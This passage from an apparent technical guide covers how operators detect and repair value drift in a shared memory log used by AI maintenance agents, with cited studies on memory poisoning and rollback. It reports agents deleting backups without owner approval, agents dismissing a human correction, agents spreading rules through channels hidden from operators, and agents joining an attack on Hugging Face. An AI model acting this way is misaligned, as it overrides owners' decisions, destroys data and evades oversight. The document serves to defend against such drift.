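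The hardest changes to detect are in values that no probe covers. Agents might become curt with junior staff or stop mentioning small mistakes to owners, and a test about deleting backups would show neither. The operator can write a new probe whenever a new goal or permission appears in the log, but many changes never appear there as either. The operator can also give reviewers pairs of live transcripts, one from a holdout and one from an agent with the log, without saying which is which. If reviewers keep objecting to transcripts from the same group, the operator can test for the behaviour they object to. Reviewers may still miss some changes, though, because a habit of not mentioning small mistakes would be hard to see in a transcript.

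## Responding to an alarm and designing a log that drifts less

Suppose the nightly probes set off an alarm because agents now delete old backups without asking in about 11% of runs, up from 2%. The operator should freeze the log, confirm the change with fresh probes, and restore the last approved version. The operator should then trace what came from the suspect entry, check the agents and files that copied it, and decide whether the looser rule should become official. If the operator traced the entry before freezing the log, agents would keep adding copies. Restoring the log before confirming the change could discard useful lessons because of a false alarm.

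### Freezing, confirming and restoring

To freeze the log, the operator makes it read-only and stops the curator. In Anthropic's memory stores, the file system rejects writes to a read-only store, so the freeze doesn't depend on agents following an instruction. The agents must still write after each task, so they need a holding file that nobody loads. They also still load the suspect log, so the operator should block every delete command that doesn't have the owner's recorded approval.

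Acting early helps because a few entries can determine whether a store ends up mostly true or mostly false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, started with ten records about one question, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, a model saw eight records drawn at random, answered the question and added its answer to the store. In two runs with the same model, seven of the eight records drawn at the first step were false. The store ended up 7% false in the run where the model answered correctly anyway, and 99% false in the run where it repeated the false answer.

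The researchers then tried adding 15 true records. Without them, the false answer took over in 47% of runs. With them, it took over in 20% of runs when they came at the start, 33% when they were spread out and 40% when they came at the end. Even 45 true records made no difference if they came at the end. Adding them at the start also worked best, and at the end worst, in a larger test. But the models were fairly small and the records were invented facts, so the result is only suggestive for a rule about asking owners.

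To confirm the alarm, the operator needs about 114 new runs with each version of the log. The runs that triggered the alarm don't count, because a chance cluster of violations would have triggered it too. If agents skip the question more often than before with both versions, the model or its tools have changed, and restoring the log won't help. An operator who can't wait for the result can restore the log first and confirm afterwards, as long as the newer entries are in the holding file.

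Anthropic's stores keep earlier versions that an operator can restore. The operator should restore the lessons file, mistake log and goals file together, because Tallam's agent kept most of its new style after Tallam restored only one file. Restoring removes good entries written since the last approval, such as a warning about the nightly export, so the operator has to review the newer entries and put the good ones back.

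Tracing what depended on a bad entry and redoing the affected steps may work better than simply deleting the entry or clearing the whole log. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs on 150 constructed tasks in which a faulty memory had already led to a wrong answer. Clearing the memory and trying again gave the right answer in 41% of cases, and deleting the memories the agent had retrieved did so in 34%. Tracing what depended on the faulty memory and redoing only the steps that mattered for the answer worked in 85% of cases and kept every sound memory.

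But 27% of those repaired cases failed again when the researchers repeated the request with the repaired store. Redoing most of the steps cut the failure rate to 7% but took four times as many model calls. An operator should therefore rerun the probes on the restored log before letting agents write to it again. The researchers also identified the faulty memories for each method, whereas an operator has to find them.

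### Tracing the entry's descendants

The lineage record shows that the agent's note about the full disk led to the entry "asking owners delays urgent work", which led to the goal "resolve urgent faults without delay". Restoring the approved log removes all three if they are newer than the last approval. The operator still has to trace them, because the original note may be old enough to be in the approved log, and because an entry derived from it could return when the good entries are added back.

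Ordinary memory systems are bad at removing material derived from a faulty source. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems and found that after a source was deleted, corrected or outdated, 70% to 94% of the affected material remained available to agents. The paper's own method first withdraws everything that came from the source, then rebuilds what still has support. In one set of tool-use tasks, it restored 22% of the repairable material after a deletion and 45% after a correction, so withdrawing everything is safe but can lose much that could have been repaired. The method was also given a complete record of which material came from which source, which few operators will have.

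Some descendants of a corrected fact don't need repair. If the owner's permission and an expiry date are each enough to justify deleting old backups, the conclusion that they can be deleted still holds when one of the two proves false. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, had a model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, these links reached only about half of the descendants of a corrected fact, but at least 95% of those that were wrong. Random links of the same number and accuracy reached about two thirds.

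On 462 questions, accuracy was 90.7% when the researchers corrected only the source and 99.6% when they also removed the outdated conclusion drawn from it. Those conclusions followed from the facts by fixed rules, but no rule determines which goal should follow from a delayed repair. An operator can withdraw derived entries selectively when they state facts about servers, but should withdraw every derived entry that affects when agents ask owners.

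### Checking agents, files and past work

Sessions that started before the restoration still have the old log in their context windows, so the operator has to end them and start new ones. The entry may also have spread outside the log. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should extend to summaries, skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files, and that tests should then check for anything left behind. For the maintenance agents, this includes cleanup scripts, scheduled jobs and the logs of other teams. Searching for the entry's wording will miss a script that deletes old backups without mentioning owners, so the operator should search for delete commands too.

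The operator also has to deal with deletions made before the alarm. If the rate jumped to 11%, the running score from the last section would probably raise an alarm within about two nights, after the agents had handled about 200 deletion jobs. If live jobs went the same way as the probes, about 22 of those jobs would have ended in deletions without permission. The operator should tell the affected owners while other copies may still exist. *MemTX* (2026) proposes recording irreversible actions separately during a repair, because changing the memory can't undo them. It also acknowledges that a repair can't reach anything whose origin nobody recorded.

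### Deciding whether to change the rule

The agents may have found a real problem, but they had no authority to solve it by not asking owners. The operator should check the incident records for how often owners replied late, what harm the delays caused and how often an owner refused. If most delays involve one owner, a second contact would solve the problem without changing the rule. If many owners reply late, the operator might amend the charter to let agents delete a backup when the owner hasn't replied within an hour, provided a second copy exists. The amended charter then needs its own approval and baseline.

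If the rule stays, the log should explain why. Cuadros and colleagues recommend superseding a bad entry with a traceable correction, because silently overwriting the entry also erases the lesson that it failed. The old wording can go in an archive that agents don't load. The correction should name the person who made it and link to the evidence. In the AI Village, agents dismissed a human correction partly because their own records contained only their search for the missing document.

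### Governance mechanisms and selection

Lam and colleagues propose a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM, that puts checks between agents and their memory:

- A write gate rejects any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts.
- A read filter removes entries that are stale or lack a trusted source.
- Access rules limit which entries each agent can retrieve.
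- An unchangeable record of raw observations lets the system correct its working memory from time to time, or roll it back.

Lam and colleagues tested none of these four proposals. They argue mathematically that if each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, then *T* rewrites can add up to *Tε*, but correcting the memory every *N* rewrites keeps the accumulated error to about *Nε*. With nightly rewrites and weekly corrections, the limit after a year would be about 7*ε* instead of 365*ε*. This assumes that each correction brings the memory back close to the truth. Raw records can correct a memory of how long an owner takes to reply, but they don't show how long an agent should be willing to wait.

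The staleness rule would also fail in a log with a duty to read. It gives each entry a weight of

*w* = exp(−(Δ*τ* / *η*)^*κ*)

where Δ*τ* is the time since an agent last successfully retrieved the entry, and *η* and *κ* set how quickly the weight falls. With *η* at 30 days and *κ* at 2, an entry that nobody has retrieved for 60 days has a weight of 0.02. But the maintenance agents load every entry 1,000 times a day, so Δ*τ* stays near zero and nothing expires. An expiry date should therefore depend on when someone last checked the entry.

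Cuadros and colleagues ask which memories should be shared. A system can keep whatever agents write, keep what does well on a test, have software apply principles that people wrote, or have a person decide. The researchers don't rank these options, because each suits different qualities. For the maintenance log, software could check whether a backup runs hourly, and a person could decide when agents may skip the question. The researchers would also separate agents' private notes, archives and current task notes from shared lessons, which need the most review.

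The study covered a system with only 12 recorded events and eight approved principles, and it had no comparison group. Human approval didn't prevent an agent from later inventing an analysis of a source it hadn't read, but it meant that a person deliberately chose the rule adopted in response. The operator approved a principle that agents should abstain in such cases.

### Comparing the design choices

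There is little evidence on the long-term effects of any option. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covered 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

| Choice | What it helps prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only charter, separate from lessons | Agents or a curator rewriting a limit | Outdated limits stay until the operator acts | Good for keeping the wording; lessons can still weaken the limit |
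| Human approval for entries that alter a norm | A lesson becoming a rule without a decision | Reviewers' time | Related tests only |
| Expiry dates | Lessons outliving the conditions behind them | Warnings about rare accidents can lapse | In live use, but no known test of its effect on drift |
| Links to raw evidence | False or exaggerated entries | Time to check them | Good for facts about code |
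| Separate stores for separate teams | One bad entry reaching everyone | Teams repeat one another's mistakes | Private stores block sharing; effect on drift untested |
| Curators built on different models | One model's bias adding up every night | More models to test | Models differ, but can share a bias |
| Reading only relevant entries | Unrelated complaints influencing a task | Agents miss warnings they don't know to look for | Mixed, from tests on facts |
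| Some agents kept off the log | Everyone making the same mistake | Those agents work without new lessons | March's simulation |
| Optional writing | Filler and poorly supported lessons | Some rare failures go unreported | Tests of task scores only |

A read-only charter is easy to set up and should be standard. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users. But a read-only charter doesn't prevent drift caused by 40 true entries about slow owners, so it can't be the only safeguard.

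Linking entries to their evidence is the best-supported measure aimed at the entries themselves. GitHub planted false memories with references to irrelevant or missing code, and in every test case its agents checked the references, noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains why filters for relevance and novelty can't catch false entries. An entry that gives the wrong year for someone's graduation is as relevant and new as one that gives the right year, so only a check against the original source can tell them apart.

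Checking entries against one another can do harm. When Chen and colleagues added a majority-agreement filter to stores whose records were mostly false at the start, the filter helped the false majority take over. Marking where records came from made no difference unless the mark was a good indicator of whether a record was true. A link to a record's source therefore helps only if a person or program checks it.

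In the same experiments, the effect of selecting records by relevance depended on how many of the initial records were false. When 10% were false, selection cut the share of runs in which the false answer took over from 53% to 3%. When 90% were false, it raised the share from about 90% to 100%. The search kept returning the same records, so the store moved towards whichever answer it had favoured at the start. An operator should therefore clean up a log before switching to selective reading. Limits should stay visible even when a search doesn't select them. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a similar rule, which keeps constraints when their status is uncertain but leaves out unverified beliefs.

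Expiry works best for facts that change. According to GitHub's *copilot memory* documentation, the system deletes unused entries after 28 days, though the timer may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses one. That suits a coding convention, but a warning about an accident that happens once a year would usually disappear before agents needed it. For such warnings, the expiry date should trigger a review instead of a deletion.

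GitHub also limits each of these memories to one code repository. If the operator split the 50 agents into five teams with separate logs, a bad entry would reach 200 sessions a day instead of 1,000, but a good warning would also reach only 200. The operator could copy checked facts between teams and keep opinions about rules in the log where they were written.

### Approving every entry or only changes to norms

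The main objection to these restraints is that each one reduces learning to some degree. Without checks, every useful lesson enters the log on the day an agent writes it, and a delay can lead to an outage that another agent already knew how to prevent. How much learning is lost to approval depends largely on which entries need it.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for agent memory, supports approval of every entry. It shows a person the difference between the proposed memory and the current one, and saves the change only if the person agrees. To compare this with approving only entries that alter a norm, suppose that:

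- the 50 agents write 1,000 entries a day, of which 40 are sound lessons
- 20 entries alter a norm, and the operator would want only one of those changes
- a reviewer needs five minutes per entry and makes the wrong decision 10% of the time
- software that looks for norm changes finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other entries

The software then sends 18 + 49 = 67 entries a day to a reviewer, and the rest enter the log directly.

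| Policy | Reviewer hours a day | Sound lessons admitted a day | Unwanted norm changes admitted a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 40 | 19 |
| Every entry, with enough reviewers | 83 | 36 | 1.9 |
| Every entry, with one reviewer working eight hours | 8 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Only entries flagged as altering a norm | 5.6 | 39.7 | 3.6 |

Requiring approval for every entry would take more than ten full-time reviewers. With only one, the backlog would grow by over 900 entries a day, and the collective would lose most of its learning. Requiring approval only for norm changes keeps nearly all the sound lessons and stops about four in five of the unwanted changes. The remaining 3.6 unwanted changes a day add up to more than 100 a month, so the operator still needs to run probes.

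The result depends most on how well the software recognises norm changes. If it found only half of them, about ten unwanted changes a day would get through. It might miss an entry like "Asking owners delays urgent work", because the sentence doesn't state a rule. The software should also flag any entry that makes a limit look burdensome or unnecessary.

Real reviews may take more work than this. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested ways to screen 120 possible memories from their own project. A filter based on source and scope sent only 4% to people for review, but 37% of the memories it admitted were unsafe. A stricter method, which didn't count agents with a shared prompt, tool or source as independent, cut the unsafe share to 3% but sent 69% to people. A simpler rule, which sent every memory without independent support to a person, was about as safe and sent 49%. If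 half the maintenance log's entries needed review, the work would take about 42 hours a day.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. When Qi and colleagues had two people judge 133 further candidates from coding agents, the two reviewers chose the same label for only 59%. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or look into it further, and the final decision was that none was safe to admit automatically. The assumed 10% error rate may therefore be too low.

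The operator can save time by reviewing the curator's changes instead of the raw entries. Anthropic's dreaming feature can hold its changes until someone reviews them. If the curator makes 60 changes in a night, reviewing them would take about five hours at the same pace. The reviewer would need to see deletions as well as additions, because deleting a limit can do as much damage as adding a permission.

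Some limits on a shared log may even improve learning. In March's model, organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the shared code slowly. Other limits can do harm. An accident may happen again after the warning about it expires, or a strict filter may reject a legitimate change. To keep such changes from being lost, the operator can let agents challenge a limit in a separate file that goes to a person and that other agents don't load.

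### Abolishing the log

An operator who finds all this too much work might remove the log. That would end drift through the log, but every session would again start without the group's lessons, and agents would have to rediscover the nightly export by causing a failure. In GitHub's test, developers merged fewer of its coding agent's changes when the agent had no memory, which gives some idea of what an operator could lose.

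Agents might also keep sharing information elsewhere. Abrahamsson and colleagues never told their agents that the store was shared, yet GPT-6 Astra agents usually read one another's entries when the prompt told them to look again. The researchers also cite the message board that agents made from a software cache during OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on it took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maintenance agents could similarly pass on a new rule about deleting backups through scripts, tickets and comments, where an operator is less likely to look for it.

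Not every model would do this, since several in the Tampere study rarely wrote anything a partner could use. But an operator who removes the log still has to deal with the other places where agents can write. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend dividing any shared state into a named area for each agent and recording what passes through it.

An operator without the staff to test and review a live log is better off with a read-only file of checked facts about the servers than with no log. The operator could update the file once a month from incident records. New lessons would arrive up to a month late, but agents would still know about the nightly export, and a complaint about one slow owner couldn't reach the whole group overnight.
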